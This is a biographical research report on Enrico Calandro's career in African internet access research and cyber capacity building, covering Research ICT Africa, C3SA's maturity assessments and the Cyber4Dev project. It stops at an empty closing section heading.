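# Enrico Calandro: career at Research ICT Africa and in cybersecurity policy research

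## Who is Enrico Calandro, and what posts has he held?

Enrico Calandro researches internet and cybersecurity policy, mostly in Africa. He studied in Perugia and Cape Town, spent years at the Cape Town think tank Research ICT Africa, and in 2020 was co-director of a new research centre at the city's university, the Cybersecurity Capacity Centre for Southern Africa (C3SA). By September 2023 he was speaking for Cyber Resilience for Development (Cyber4Dev), an EU-funded project that helped countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America build cyber resilience. Over those years his focus moved from unequal access to the internet towards states' capacity to keep it secure.

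Both subjects bear on Africa's digital growth. *Africa's digital edge* (2026), a brief from the European Union Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), describes growing connectivity, strong use of mobile money and better digital capacity in government as signs of the continent's economic potential, and exposure to cybercrime as the vulnerability that comes with them. According to Security Praxis' *Africa's cyber future*, most African firms and institutions remain below the "cyber poverty line", a benchmark for acceptable security. New internet users, some of whom keep money on their phones, therefore depend on systems that their banks and governments may not be able to protect.

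### The organisations in his career

Research ICT Africa studies digital policy and regulation, and in 2018 it was working across 20 African countries, according to *Alison Gillwald* (2018), a biography from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. Gillwald, then executive director of Research ICT Africa, is a former regulator who joined the founding council of South Africa's telecommunications authority in 1997.

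Calandro worked for the Parliamentary Forum of the Southern African Development Community (SADC), a regional organisation of 16 states. The forum brings together members of the region's national parliaments. SADC matters to cybersecurity because African governments have found it easier to agree on the subject within regions than across the continent. Security Praxis counts only 15 of the African Union's 55 members as having signed and ratified the Malabo Convention, the continental treaty on cybersecurity and personal data, while SADC and its West African counterpart have each adopted a cybercrime directive.

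Cyber capacity building is help, usually from donors, that enables states to write cybersecurity policy and law, train staff and respond to incidents. In October 2023, Calandro moderated a discussion at the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's yearly meeting on internet policy, in which Louise Marie Hurel, a researcher at a security and defence think tank in London, divided this work into three kinds: ordinary skills projects; help in a crisis, such as Costa Rica needed after a large cyber incident; and support during or after a war, as in Ukraine (IGF 2023, transcript).

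So many donors and contractors now work in this field that they get in one another's way. Hiroto Yamazaki of Japan's development agency told the same session that there were too many parties to coordinate. Tereza Horejsova of the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise (GFCE) described a competitive business in which organisations withhold information because they expect sharing less to bring them more projects. GFCE exists to coordinate capacity building among governments, companies and researchers. In a report on its annual meeting, GFCE (2022) listed "reducing fragmentation of efforts" as one of its tasks.

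C3SA has a similar purpose on a regional scale. It set out to be a single point of entry for cybersecurity training and research in southern Africa, and to keep the organisations active there from duplicating one another's work. Research ICT Africa's *Cybersecurity Capacity Centre for Southern Africa (C3SA)* names five partners in the launch:

- the University of Cape Town, which hosts the centre
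- Research ICT Africa
- the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre at Oxford
- Oxford's Department of Computer Science
- the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs

### Education and first posts

Calandro earned a master's degree in communication sciences at the University of Perugia, then became a trainee in the European Commission's directorate-general for Information Society and Media. According to Research ICT Africa, which gives the fullest account of his early career, he also worked as a business developer in the private technology sector. It does not name the company, and he could have held the job before or after the traineeship.

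In Namibia, he was a technical adviser to the SADC Parliamentary Forum's information technology programme, under the UN's framework for technical cooperation. GFCE's *Enrico Calandro* calls the programme "e-Parliament". He also held an international cooperation fellowship from the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UNDESA). The fellowship may well have paid for the Namibian post, since both belong to UN cooperation work, but none of his biographies connects the two.

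Calandro holds a PhD in Business Administration from the University of Cape Town's Graduate School of Business. He specialised in telecommunications policy, within a programme on managing infrastructure reform and regulation. Research ICT Africa, the think tank where he mainly worked during the next stage of his career, has a similar focus.

Calandro's other two awards are a fellowship from the Open Technology Fund, an American funder of work on internet freedom, and the Amy Mahan scholarship award for the advancement of ICT policy in Africa. The fellowship was on information controls, meaning censorship, surveillance and other restrictions on what people can read and say online.

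None of his biographies gives dates for any of this, but some can be estimated. He had the doctorate and all three awards by September 2016, when they were listed in *Enrico Colandro*, a profile that misspells his surname, published by CIPESA, a Ugandan-based organisation that works on technology policy in eastern and southern Africa. Research ICT Africa, in a biography written in 2017 or later, credits him with eight years of work on digital access and development. ITU's *The impact of unequal access to ICT infrastructure*, which includes a biography for a 2020 event on the geography of COVID-19, gives the figure as ten years. Both figures suggest that he started research around 2009 or 2010. This estimate is rough, because people copy such phrases from one biography to the next without updating them, and the count may include his doctoral research. If it is about right, he earned the Perugia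 degree and completed the Commission traineeship in the 2000s, and held the Namibian post in the late 2000s or early 2010s.

### Research ICT Africa

The year Calandro joined Research ICT Africa is also missing. The earliest firm date is September 2016, when CIPESA introduced him as a senior researcher there.

Calandro's speaker profile for the 2015 Internet Governance Forum lists a second title, research manager, but does not establish when he held it. IGF's *Enrico Calandro* mentions something he had been doing "since January 2017", so somebody revised the profile more than a year after the event. He may have been research manager in 2015, before he was senior researcher in 2016, or he may have taken the title in 2017 or later, after his time as senior researcher.

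In January 2017, Calandro began to lead the Regional Academic Network on IT Policies (RANITP), a network of academic researchers. IGF describes the network's theme as cloud computing, while Research ICT Africa describes it more broadly as "digital transformation". During these years he also did his own research and published on internet access and digital inequality.

By 2020 his title was senior research associate. He still held it on 31 October and 1 November 2022, when the South African and Dutch foreign ministries hosted a regional meeting on cyber policy in Pretoria with Research ICT Africa and the think tank Observer Research Foundation America (ORF America). ORF America's programme lists him as opening the second day and moderating two sessions, one on partnerships between governments and companies and the other on cyber capacity building for sustainable development. His documented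 time at Research ICT Africa runs from September 2016 to November 2022, though he probably started earlier.

### Co-director of C3SA

C3SA, a university centre with Research ICT Africa as one of several partners, began work in March 2020 with Calandro as co-director. He kept his position at Research ICT Africa, so the two roles are easy to confuse. He was never listed as a director of the think tank, where Gillwald was executive director.

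He led C3SA with Wallace Chigona, a professor of information systems at the University of Cape Town. It is unclear how they divided the leadership. C3SA's staff list gives Chigona as director and Calandro as co-director, but C3SA's *Prof Wallace Chigona* describes Chigona as "a co-Director".

### Advisory roles

Calandro's outside appointments came mostly between 2018 and 2020, from organisations that already worked closely together. He first joined the GFCE's Advisory Board. *Proud to announce Advisory Board 2018-2020* (GFCE, 2018) lists him as representing Research ICT Africa, alongside members from Chatham House, DiploFoundation and the Asia-Pacific internet registry APNIC. The twelve-member board took office on 1 June 2018. GFCE described its role as giving strategic guidance, advising on the content of the forum's initiatives and encouraging the forum's different kinds of members to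 share expertise.

Calandro stayed on the board for a second term, from 2020 to 2022, and was one of only three of the previous twelve members to do so (GFCE, 2020). The board represents civil society within the GFCE, and the forum counts academics and technical specialists as civil society, as well as non-governmental organisations.

In June 2020 he also became chair of the GFCE's Research Committee, for a term to 2022. The committee had ten members and first met online that August. It supported the forum's yearly research agenda on capacity building, and one of its main tasks was to help the GFCE's working groups turn loose ideas into researchable questions. The job was more substantial than a board seat because it gave him a part in deciding what the field would study.

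Enrico Calandro and Andrea Calderaro are commonly confused but are different people, and the committee membership list that GFCE (2020) published includes both. Calderaro works on international relations and cyber diplomacy, and EU Cyber Direct's *Andrea Calderaro* identifies him as the director of that EU programme.

In January 2020, Calandro joined the Technical Advisory Board of the Constellation of Cyber Centres, a group led by Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre. Two months later, C3SA opened with the same Oxford centre as a partner. He was also an expert consultant on cross-border data flows for a UN Development Programme centre on technology and sustainable development. The GFCE profile presents that consultancy as recent but gives no year.

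### Cyber4Dev and his present role

At the Pretoria meeting in late 2022, Calandro appeared only as a member of Research ICT Africa. Nthabiseng Pule spoke for C3SA in a session that Calandro moderated, and Nick Small took part as Cyber4Dev's regional coordinator. The earliest dated record of Calandro representing Cyber4Dev is from 21 and 22 September 2023, when he addressed a conference on cyber skills held by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. He may have joined Cyber4Dev before the Pretoria meeting, since he held more than one position at once for much of his career.

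Northern Ireland Cooperation Overseas, a public body that delivers aid projects, implemented Cyber4Dev with the British and Dutch foreign ministries and Estonia's Information System Authority, according to Calandro's slides, *Building Cyber Resilience for Development* (2023). The Estonian agency and Calandro's former think tank, Research ICT Africa, both use the initials RIA. In documents about Cyber4Dev, "RIA" refers to the Estonian agency.

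On 10 October he moderated the Internet Governance Forum session on coordination, which he had helped to organise. IGF (2023) listed him under Cyber Resilience for Development (Cyber4Dev), in the technical community of the Western European group. He spoke "from an implementer point of view" and said that he had been working for a project delivering capacity building. On 24 October he spoke at a public roundtable in Florence, and European University Institute's *Transnational governance of cyber capacity building* (2023) also lists him under Cyber4Dev. The roundtable closed a two-day event that was also the project's final conference, according to European University Institute's *Building cyber capacity with the Global South* (2023).

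He appears without a job title on all three occasions. He clearly spoke for Cyber4Dev in public and had worked on its delivery, but it is not known whether he managed part of it, advised it or was one of its experts.

The Florence roundtable is the last dated evidence of where he worked, but it cannot show what position he holds today. Cyber4Dev ran from 1 December 2017 to 26 January 2024, according to *Cyber Resilience for Development (Cyber4Dev)* (2023), an entry on Capacity4dev, the European Commission's development platform.

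The C3SA and GFCE websites still list Calandro as co-director of C3SA, but both profiles are undated and clearly old. C3SA's *Dr Enrico Calandro* also describes him as a senior research associate at Research ICT Africa and a member of the GFCE Advisory Board, a combination that fits the years 2020 to 2022. The GFCE still lists him as chair of its Research Committee, though the term it announced for that committee ended in 2022. The most recent firmly dated biography that names him as co-director is the ITU's, from 2020. He may still hold the post, but no dated evidence from 2024 to 2026 confirms this or shows him in another, so his present role is uncertain.

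## What did he study at Research ICT Africa, and with whom?

At Research ICT Africa, Calandro studied why so many Africans were offline, and why those who got online often paid a lot for a slow connection. He worked with economists, legally minded policy researchers and several computer scientists, so his publications range from household surveys to measurements of network traffic.

His most frequent co-author was Alison Gillwald, the think tank's executive director. As an adjunct professor at the University of Cape Town's Graduate School of Business, she also supervised his doctorate, and she edited the series that included their 2013 paper on mobile internet. In his doctoral thesis, *Governing Regional Telecommunication Networks in a Developing Region*, Calandro (2015) thanks her as "my boss, mentor and supervisor". They wrote together on mobile internet, public Wi-Fi and internet governance,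 always with at least one other author, and it is hard to tell which ideas in that work were his.

These publications date his early career better than his biographies do. He had the idea for his thesis in 2009, while working in Namibia. He won the Amy Mahan scholarship in 2010 and graduated on 19 December 2015, according to Research ICT Africa's *Amy Mahan Scholarship second PhD graduate* (2016). In the thesis, dated February 2015, he thanks Gillwald for five years of supervision and his colleagues at the think tank for four years together, so he probably joined the think tank in 2010 or 2011.

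### Phones as a way online

*Understanding internet going mobile* (Stork, Calandro and Gillwald, 2013) examines how people in eleven African countries got online and what kept others offline. Christoph Stork, an economist, led the household surveys behind the paper, and Calandro and Mpho Moyo coordinated the companion work on prices and regulation. Stork, Calandro and Gillwald released a short version as a policy brief, *Internet going mobile*, in 2012 and also published the study as a journal article in August 2013.

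Phone company figures cannot show whether a customer is poor or why other people are not customers, so the survey team went to households. In each country they divided the census areas into urban and rural, then drew areas at random, with each area's chance of selection proportional to its size. They listed the households in each chosen area, picked 24 at random, and picked one person aged 15 or over from each.

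The team wanted national percentages accurate to within five points, at 95% confidence. For a simple random sample, the standard formula gives 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05², or about 384 people. But neighbours tend to resemble one another, so 24 households in one place yield less information than 24 scattered across a country, and the team therefore doubled the minimum to 768. They also drew 60% of the sample from towns, then weighted the answers to match the actual split between town and country.

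In 2011/12, 15.5% of people aged 15 or over used the internet across ten of the countries (the average leaves out Nigeria). The figures for each country, from Stork and colleagues, were:

| Country | Used the internet | Users who first went online by phone | Users who went online by phone in the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 33.7% | 34.9% | 70.6% |
| Botswana | 29.0% | 29.4% | 64.1% |
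| Kenya | 26.3% | 31.1% | 77.8% |
| Nigeria | 18.4% | 54.8% | 74.9% |
| Namibia | 16.2% | 49.9% | 87.3% |
| Cameroon | 14.1% | 17.9% | 29.7% |
| Ghana | 12.7% | 29.5% | 61.2% |
| Uganda | 7.9% | 71.8% | 81.3% |
| Rwanda | 6.0% | 29.2% | 70.9% |
| Tanzania | 3.5% | 54.2% | 74.7% |
| Ethiopia | 2.7% | 66.7% | 80.9% |

Most users first went online by phone in only four countries: Uganda, Ethiopia, Nigeria and Tanzania. In most of the others, people had started on a computer and added the phone later. By 2011/12, though, more than 60% of users in every country except Cameroon were going online by phone. The percentages for the least connected countries are not very reliable. In a sample of 768, Ethiopia's 2.7% would be about 21 people, though the extra interviews in towns probably raised that number.

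Non-users most often lacked skills or a device. Only 5% of non-users in Ethiopia called the internet too expensive. Stork and colleagues connect this with the state monopoly's politically set prices, but a simpler explanation is that 87% of Ethiopian non-users did not know what the internet was and so had no view on its cost.

Women made up between 10% and 30% of mobile internet users in Uganda, Ethiopia and Rwanda. Stork, Gillwald and a colleague had earlier found that women were as likely as men to own a phone once income and education were taken into account. The 2013 paper therefore recommends better schooling and job opportunities for women over special handsets or tariffs. It also recommends encouraging competition between mobile networks, cutting taxes on devices, letting operators share infrastructure, designing government services for phones before computers, and paying more attention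 to "trust, privacy and security", in which Calandro later specialised.

The World Economic Forum (2015) described an eleven-country survey from 2011 and 2012, with matching figures, as the most reliable available. By the think tank's 2017 survey, internet use had risen to 50% in South Africa and 30% in Nigeria, but had barely changed in Kenya, at 26%. ITU (2025) puts internet use across Africa at 36%. Coverage is no longer the main obstacle, since mobile broadband networks reach 92% of Africans, according to Telecompaper's *GSMA highlights 64% mobile internet usage gap in Africa*.

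### Free Wi-Fi and the price of data

Phones made it cheaper to get online, but data remained expensive, and poorer South Africans used mobile internet sparingly. *Developing Smart public Wi-Fi in South Africa* (Geerdts, Gillwald and colleagues, 2016) examined whether free public Wi-Fi could help. Christopher Geerdts led the study, and Calandro, Chenai Chair, Moyo and Broc Rademan contributed to it. The 2013 paper had concluded that mobile internet was overtaking shared access points such as telecentres. With public Wi-Fi, people can connect on their own phones instead of queuing for a telecentre computer.

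Geerdts used documents and interviews to study nine free government Wi-Fi projects, as he explained at the Internet Governance Forum session *Public Wi-Fi/Open access models in developing countries* (2016). The team also ran an online questionnaire for users. They mainly compared Tshwane, the metropolitan area that includes Pretoria, with the Western Cape.

The city of Tshwane paid for the whole hotspot network. From 2013, the non-profit Project Isizwe and a network operator built the hotspots quickly, at costs agreed three years ahead. The city had not held an open tender, and Isizwe's package for local authorities included advice on bypassing tender processes. The network was closed to competing providers.

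The Western Cape government signed up as a large guaranteed customer for a new fibre and Wi-Fi network, whose operator could also sell to private customers. Cape Town paid for part of the infrastructure so that internet providers had less to invest upfront. This was slower but left room for competition. Cost is not a clear reason to choose either Tshwane's or Cape Town's model, because Geerdts and colleagues call Tshwane's provider relatively expensive but say Cape Town's model costs more to implement.

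The greater risk is that a project's sponsor loses interest. In the smaller towns of Knysna and Stellenbosch, an enthusiastic company had led the first public Wi-Fi project and then left, and the municipality did not have the staff to continue it. Tshwane depended on public money in much the same way. A city considering free Wi-Fi would need its own budget and technicians, and it would do well to start with schools and colleges, where Geerdts and colleagues expected the greatest benefits.

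### Why a distant server slows a service

Calandro also worked with computer scientists on the quality of internet connections. *Measuring broadband performance in South Africa* (2013) is by Marshini Chetty, Srikanth Sundaresan, Sachit Muckaden, Nick Feamster and Calandro. He later cited it as evidence that poor network performance helps keep Africans offline. Two more papers followed. *Peering at the Internet's Frontier* (2014) covers how African internet providers connect to one another, and *Performance Barriers to Cloud Services in Africa's Public Sector* (2018) covers delays in reaching the cloud services that public bodies use.

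*Internet development in Africa*, also from 2018, gives the fullest account of the problem. Calandro wrote it with Josiah Chavula of the University of Cape Town and Amreesh Phokeer of AFRINIC, the registry that hands out internet addresses in Africa. They wanted to know where African websites were hosted and how much delay this caused.

Latency is the time a message takes to reach the server and return. Loading a page takes several of these round trips, because the browser has to open a connection, usually agree on encryption, and then request the page and its parts. Calandro and colleagues measured a median round trip of about 50 milliseconds to sites hosted in the reader's own country, so a page that needed ten round trips in sequence would involve a wait of about half a second. For sites hosted elsewhere, national medians ran from 100 to 300 milliseconds, or one to three seconds for the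 same page. A faster line does little to shorten this wait, because bandwidth determines how much data arrives per second, not how long each request takes to travel.

They tested about 1,100 local news websites, chosen because people mostly write and read local news in the same country. For five days they ran traceroute, a tool that records each step on the way to a server, and obtained 19,299 successful traces. About 85% of the sites were hosted outside their own country, most of them in the United States and Europe. Foreign hosting is generally cheaper for the publisher, but the reader's internet provider then pays for international capacity to bring the page back and passes the cost on to customers.

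The 85% figure overstates the distance, however. Many foreign hosts are content delivery networks, which keep copies of a site on servers in several countries. Cloudflare, the largest host in the sample, had servers in Cape Town and Johannesburg. The median round trip in South Africa was 22 milliseconds to local sites and 25 to "remote" ones, a difference no reader would notice.

Hosting a website locally does not guarantee a short route either. In Ghana, one request for the government's website, which was hosted in the country, went through South Africa, Britain and South Africa again before returning to Ghana, which took 380 milliseconds. The median time in Ghana was 205 milliseconds for local sites and 127 for remote ones, and local sites were also slower in Morocco. The cause is a lack of peering, the direct exchange of traffic between neighbouring providers. Without it, a message between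 two networks in the same city may have to travel through another continent.

This makes the paper's advice on peering, that governments should encourage providers to connect at local exchange points, its most important recommendation. Calandro and his colleagues also urged governments to attract investment in data centres, lower the price of local hosting and promote content delivery networks. They first say that 45% of the steps on these routes lay outside the reader's home country, and later that 68% of the path lay outside Africa. These figures cannot both be right if they describe the same thing.

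The paper also used the think tank's 2017 survey, in which the cost of data was the most common obstacle in all seven countries. The share of respondents who named it ranged from 32% in Nigeria to 52% in Ghana. In every country, fewer than 9% named a lack of content in their own language, which many earlier studies had treated as a major barrier.

### Why regional policy failed

Much of this research measured connections and prices. In *Measuring Digital Rights for the Attainment of Internet Universality*, an article for the website CircleID, Calandro objected that official targets for the information society mostly track physical connectivity. In his thesis, he also went beyond connectivity and studied the institutions that make telecommunications policy.

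Calandro asked why SADC had failed to harmonise its members' telecommunications rules, although they had agreed that a common market would attract investment and lower prices. He analysed the region's treaties and model laws, interviewed people who had helped create its institutions, and checked their accounts against one another and the documents.

His explanation starts with SADC's shortage of money and expertise, which left it dependent on donors, consultants and international agencies. He calls them an "epistemic community", a term from political science for a network of experts who share beliefs about policy. They brought reform plans designed for richer countries with stronger institutions. The first round drew on American free-market ideas, and the second on a European model of harmonisation. National governments usually joined at the end, in workshops held to approve a finished text,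 and so had little stake in the result. The regional rules were largely voluntary, and many never became national law.

From this he concludes that capacity building can be an instrument of foreign policy that outside states use to spread their own values and models. But he credits the first round with helping to separate regulators from government ministries, and he doubts that any member state would have begun reform without outside support. This complicates his case, since in his account the same outsiders are both the cause of reform and a reason for its failure. He bases the theory on a single region and suggests testing it in others.

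As a result, mobile data was expensive. In early 2014 a gigabyte cost $13.70 in South Africa, the cheapest of the SADC countries in the think tank's index. Calandro recommended involving national governments from the planning stage and dropping the attempt to harmonise whole legal frameworks. He thought SADC would do better with narrower measures on subjects such as digital television or cybersecurity, adopted regionally and then put into national law.

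The thesis is very probably the work cited as "Calandro 2015" in his 2019 paper with Nils Berglund. The university's record gives the thesis's recommended citation as "Calandro, E. 2015", and the subject fits.

Calandro also proposed opening regional policymaking to companies, civil society and technical experts, with donors taking part as equals and no longer setting the agenda. This is the "multistakeholder" model of internet governance. African governments had little influence in ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names, and tended to turn to the ITU, where states negotiate with one another. Calandro returned to the subject with Gillwald and Nicolo Zingales in *Mapping Multistakeholderism in Internet Governance*, a paper on what the model implies for Africa. Africa Portal's *Enrico Calandro, Dr* dates the paper to 26 October 2016.

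## What has his work in cyber capacity building produced?

In his thesis, Calandro advised SADC to stop harmonising whole legal frameworks and to cooperate on narrower subjects such as cybersecurity. Five years later he was co-director of a centre that measured how well the region's states could protect themselves online. During his time there, the centre mostly produced assessments. These covered Uganda in 2020, the sixteen SADC countries in 2021, and public awareness in three of those countries.

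### Setting up C3SA

C3SA cancelled its launch event, planned for 30 March 2020, when South Africa declared a national disaster over COVID-19. Its staff still started work that month, with training from Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC), according to the University of Oxford's *Launch of new academic centre will help to develop cybersecurity of African countries*. The Norwegian foreign ministry and the British Foreign Office paid for C3SA. The University of Cape Town housed it in the Department of Information Systems, Oxford provided the method, and researchers from the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs took part in the assessments. Oxford wanted regional centres to take over part of its research, and C3SA was the second, after one in Melbourne.

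Calandro's argument for the centre was similar to the one in his earlier work on internet access. He said that people in places with weak institutions and little money have both poor connections and poor security, which puts them at "high risk of further marginalisation". His co-director, Wallace Chigona, said the centre would train local researchers, assess countries, teach postgraduates, and pass the findings to policymakers. Chigona wanted the assessments to explain national cybersecurity capacity "from an African perspective", although the tool for them came from Oxford.

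### How the CMM grades a country

The Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model for Nations (CMM) is in essence a long checklist. GCSCC developed it in 2014, and by 2021 researchers had used it for more than 120 reviews in over 85 countries. GCSCC's *Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model for Nations (CMM) 2021 Edition* (2021) divides the subject into five dimensions, which contain 23 factors in all:

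| Dimension | What reviewers examine | Factors |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and strategy | National strategy, incident response, critical infrastructure, defence | 4 |
| Culture and society | Attitudes to risk, trust in online services, personal data, reporting of cybercrime, media | 5 |
| Knowledge and capabilities | Awareness campaigns, education, professional training, research | 4 |
| Legal and regulatory frameworks | Laws, the capacity to enforce them, cooperation against cybercrime | 4 |
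| Standards and technologies | Security standards and controls, software quality, network resilience, the security market, disclosure of flaws | 6 |

Most factors have several aspects, and reviewers place each aspect at one of five stages:

- **Start-up:** there is nothing yet, or only early discussion.
- **Formative:** some activity exists, but it is new, disorganised or poorly defined.
- **Established:** the main elements are in place and working, though nobody has thought hard about how to divide resources among them.
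- **Strategic:** the country has chosen its priorities to suit its own circumstances.
- **Dynamic:** the country can change its strategy quickly as threats change, and it gives a lead to others.

Each stage has a list of indicators, most of them yes-or-no questions, and a country must show evidence for all of them to reach that stage. To reach the established stage in government awareness-raising, for instance, a country needs a coordinated national programme explicitly linked to its national cybersecurity strategy. A government that ran excellent campaigns but had no strategy would not qualify. Recommendations are based on the missing indicators, so this government would be advised to write a strategy and connect its campaigns to it.

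The evidence comes from documents and group discussions. *Reviewing cybersecurity capacity in a COVID-19 environment* (Bagui, Boorman and colleagues, 2020), which Calandro co-wrote, describes the usual procedure. The host government invites officials, police, companies, academics, civil society groups and foreign partners to at least ten discussions over three or four days. Each discussion covers about two dimensions. The moderator encourages participants to challenge one another until they agree on a stage or make clear where they differ, and nobody may later reveal who said what. Researchers compare the answers with documents and write a report. Oxford's technical board reviews the report, and the government comments on it and then decides whether to publish it.

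### Uganda's two reviews

Uganda had its first review in 2015. GCSCC's *Cybersecurity Capacity Review of the Republic of Uganda* says that GCSCC and the Commonwealth Telecommunications Organisation carried it out through a three-day consultation, whose participants included academics and officials from the defence, justice and finance ministries. The reviewers placed the country between "initial" and "formative", the two lowest stages. CREST's *Other Research Assessment*, which summarises the result, mentions that Uganda already had a national computer emergency response team but was still developing its national strategy. Those are separate factors within the CMM's first dimension, so the overall grade doesn't show that Uganda was further along on one than the other.

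Uganda's National Information Technology Authority invited GCSCC and C3SA to repeat the exercise in April 2020. It was to be C3SA's first review, and the researchers had to do it online because of travel restrictions. Cybil Portal's *CMM Review Uganda*, an entry in the GFCE's public catalogue of capacity-building projects, lists Calandro as the contact and shows the project running from April to October.

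The team made three main changes. They wrote a longer study of the documents beforehand because they expected to learn less from online discussions. They reduced the groups from 10–15 people to about five so that participants would not talk over one another. They also spread the sessions over three weeks, which left time to go through the notes in between.

Even so, fewer people came than the team had expected. Participants had to connect from home, so the research was limited by the unequal internet access that Calandro had studied for a decade. Internet penetration in the country was 14%, a figure that Bagui and colleagues took from Research ICT Africa. Participants with poor connections often had to switch off their video, and the moderator could not tell from their faces whether they were confused, bored or reluctant to answer. The low attendance left gaps in the data, and asking the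 host follow-up questions delayed the project.

He and his co-authors concluded that an online review was possible but needed more preparation, with briefings for participants, extra interviews with experts and a workshop to check the findings. They also warned against generalising from one case, because Uganda's officials already knew the CMM from 2015 and a country new to it would probably find the online version harder. Their paper is about the method and does not give Uganda's new grades, so it does not show how far the country had progressed in five years.

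### The report on SADC

C3SA then applied the CMM to a whole region. Its *Southern African Development Community Cybersecurity Maturity Report 2021* (2021) covers all sixteen member states, most of which had never had such an assessment. The researchers used existing CMM reports, the ITU's Global Cybersecurity Index, a World Development Report, regional reports and news articles rather than holding a full review in each country, and they interviewed experts where information was missing. They sorted each country's material by dimension and compared the dimensions across the region. This was a practical way to cover sixteen states during a pandemic, but the results are less reliable than those of full reviews because the material varied in age and quality between countries.

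The region did poorly on policy and strategy, where the gap with the rest of the world "remains wide", according to C3SA (2022). Few SADC countries had a comprehensive national strategy, a process for responding to incidents or a framework for protecting critical infrastructure. Awareness of risk was low, and the campaigns meant to raise it were disjointed. C3SA's announcement summarizes these results without giving grades for individual countries.

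Speaking as co-director before the study's online launch on 30 March 2022, Calandro called on every SADC country to prioritise a comprehensive strategy and said they would then have to work hard to implement it. His thesis had also found weak implementation of SADC's telecommunications rules. Chigona, speaking alongside him, asked governments to make cybersecurity a top political priority.

The University of Cape Town's library record credits the report to "C3SA researchers", working with colleagues from Oxford and the Norwegian institute. That credit doesn't establish Calandro as an author. He is confirmed only as a co-director who presented the findings to the public.

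Calandro himself wrote a similar proposal for South Africa. In *Research ICT Africa submission discussion document on cybersecurity*, he asked the country's communications regulator to help arrange a national maturity assessment. The assessment would identify where policy had to change, and the government would use it to build a national strategy, supported by a training programme.

### Awareness campaigns during the pandemic

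C3SA's researchers also used the CMM in a narrower study, *The impact of COVID-19 on cybersecurity awareness-raising and mindset* (Bagui, Lusinga and colleagues, 2023). It examined whether people in Botswana, Lesotho and Malawi had become more careful because the pandemic had pushed schooling, work and shopping online. Calandro is the sixth of the eight authors and Chigona the seventh. The team chose three countries with roughly average cybersecurity capacity for the region, reviewed the literature and official documents, and interviewed selected informants in depth.

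Awareness campaigns had gained some momentum since the start of the pandemic, but the public's cybersecurity mindset had not improved. The paper attributes this to infrequent, poor-quality campaigns and a lack of training, education and direct experience. It recommends more and better campaigns.

This matters for the CMM because it grades awareness-raising under knowledge and capabilities, but mindset under culture and society. A government could earn a higher grade for its campaigns while its citizens kept clicking on fraudulent links. The finding rests on informants' judgement, though. To measure a change in mindset, the researchers would have needed to survey the public before and after the campaigns.

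### Who takes part in a CMM review

Critics also fault the CMM for relying on informants. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (2026) objects that a review records "what elite institutional stakeholders can attest to". Officials and company managers can say whether a country has a cybercrime law, but they may know little about a household that shares one phone. The objection is fair, since the host government chooses whom to invite.

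The same paper reports a more political criticism from Hurel, the London researcher who later sat on Calandro's panel at the Internet Governance Forum. Hurel argues that the CMM and the ITU's index risk entrenching a narrow, technocratic idea of a capable state, shaped too much by donors and richer countries.

The paper's third piece of evidence is weaker. Creese, Dutton and Esteve-González, who work with GCSCC, compared 78 countries and found that economic development and the scale of internet use explained most of the regional differences in culture-and-society scores. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* treats this as a sign that national averages can hide how people live. A comparison between countries cannot establish that, though it may well be true, because the differences that averages hide are within countries.

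The best available defence of the CMM is that governments find it useful. In an independent evaluation in February 2020, representatives of reviewed countries said that it had helped them write strategies, define responsibilities, and work together across government. Funding for capacity building often rose afterwards. GCSCC also cites an independent study with similar findings. The British foreign ministry commissioned that study, and the ministry's predecessor helped pay for C3SA. These benefits are real, but they go to the officials who take part, so they do not answer the complaint about who is left out. Reviewers could address this complaint by adding household surveys like those Research ICT Africa had run for years.

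### Cyber4Dev and the coordination of donors

Cyber4Dev put more effort into training and advising countries and less into grading them. Its large international team worked in nine priority countries, including Botswana, Mauritius and Rwanda, and in others as needed. According to Cybil Portal, the team trained over 7,500 people, helped the Dominican Republic draft a cybersecurity law and helped Ecuador develop its first national strategy. In Botswana, it worked with C3SA to prepare competitors for the Cyber 9/12 Strategy Challenge, a contest in responding to cyber crises.

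Calandro's own contribution is clearest in the advice he gave at ENISA's cyber skills conference in September 2023. He recommended that EU-funded projects abroad use the European Cybersecurity Skills Framework (ECSF), ENISA's description of the main cybersecurity jobs and the skills and knowledge each requires. He wanted projects to plan their training around it, revise existing courses to match it and use it to measure progress. Projects would then have a common language and could build on each other's training. He also told donors to put people first, and to build institutions and technical systems through them.

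He added that this would support the EU's ambition to be a "global reference body" on cyber skills. That ambition is in tension with his thesis, which criticised imported European models. A list of job skills is much easier to adapt than a legal framework, but the countries receiving the training would still need to help decide which skills they require.

In October 2023 he moderated a session at the Internet Governance Forum that dealt with coordination more broadly. Anatolie Golovco, who advised Moldova's prime minister, told the panel that donors buy sophisticated tools because people learn more slowly than project deadlines allow. Germany's cyber ambassador, Regine Grienberger, said that her ministry could plan only one year ahead, while the countries it helped had much longer-term needs. Japan's development agency gave an example of successful coordination. It had been about to assess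 Cambodia's national incident response team when it learned that Cyber4Dev had already done so, and it used those results instead.

Calandro mostly drew the speakers out, but he also said that projects should be monitored while they were running, so that donors could see where their money went. He added that other countries could copy Moldova's small working groups of donors. He also promoted the tools of the GFCE, whose Research Committee he had chaired. The Cybil portal lists past and current projects by country and subject, and a "clearinghouse" matches governments' requests with donors and contractors. He urged everyone present to consult both before starting a project, and said that some organisations and donors still did not know about them. The GFCE's Tereza Horejsova admitted in the same session that the portal's usefulness depends on what donors and contractors choose to share. The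 organisers hoped to turn the discussion into a policy brief for the GFCE, the European Commission and others.

### C3SA in 2025 and 2026

C3SA has outlasted the project that created it, which Cybil Portal lists as running from January 2020 to December 2021. Its main recent achievement is a contribution to the updated National Cybersecurity Strategy Guide, a handbook for governments that 37 organisations helped to prepare, with support from the ITU and the World Bank. The guide came out on 18 December 2025. It covers governance, critical infrastructure, risk management, incident response, training and awareness, legislation, and international cooperation, so it directly addresses the lack of national strategies that C3SA had found in the SADC region. Thabela-Chimboza (2026), in *C3SA Celebrates Key Contribution to the Updated National Cybersecurity Strategy Guide*, names Chigona, Laban Bagui,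 Zainab Ruhwanya and Tendani Thabela-Chimboza, but not Calandro, as the people who led the centre's contribution.

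## What does he argue about cybersecurity and digital sovereignty in Africa?

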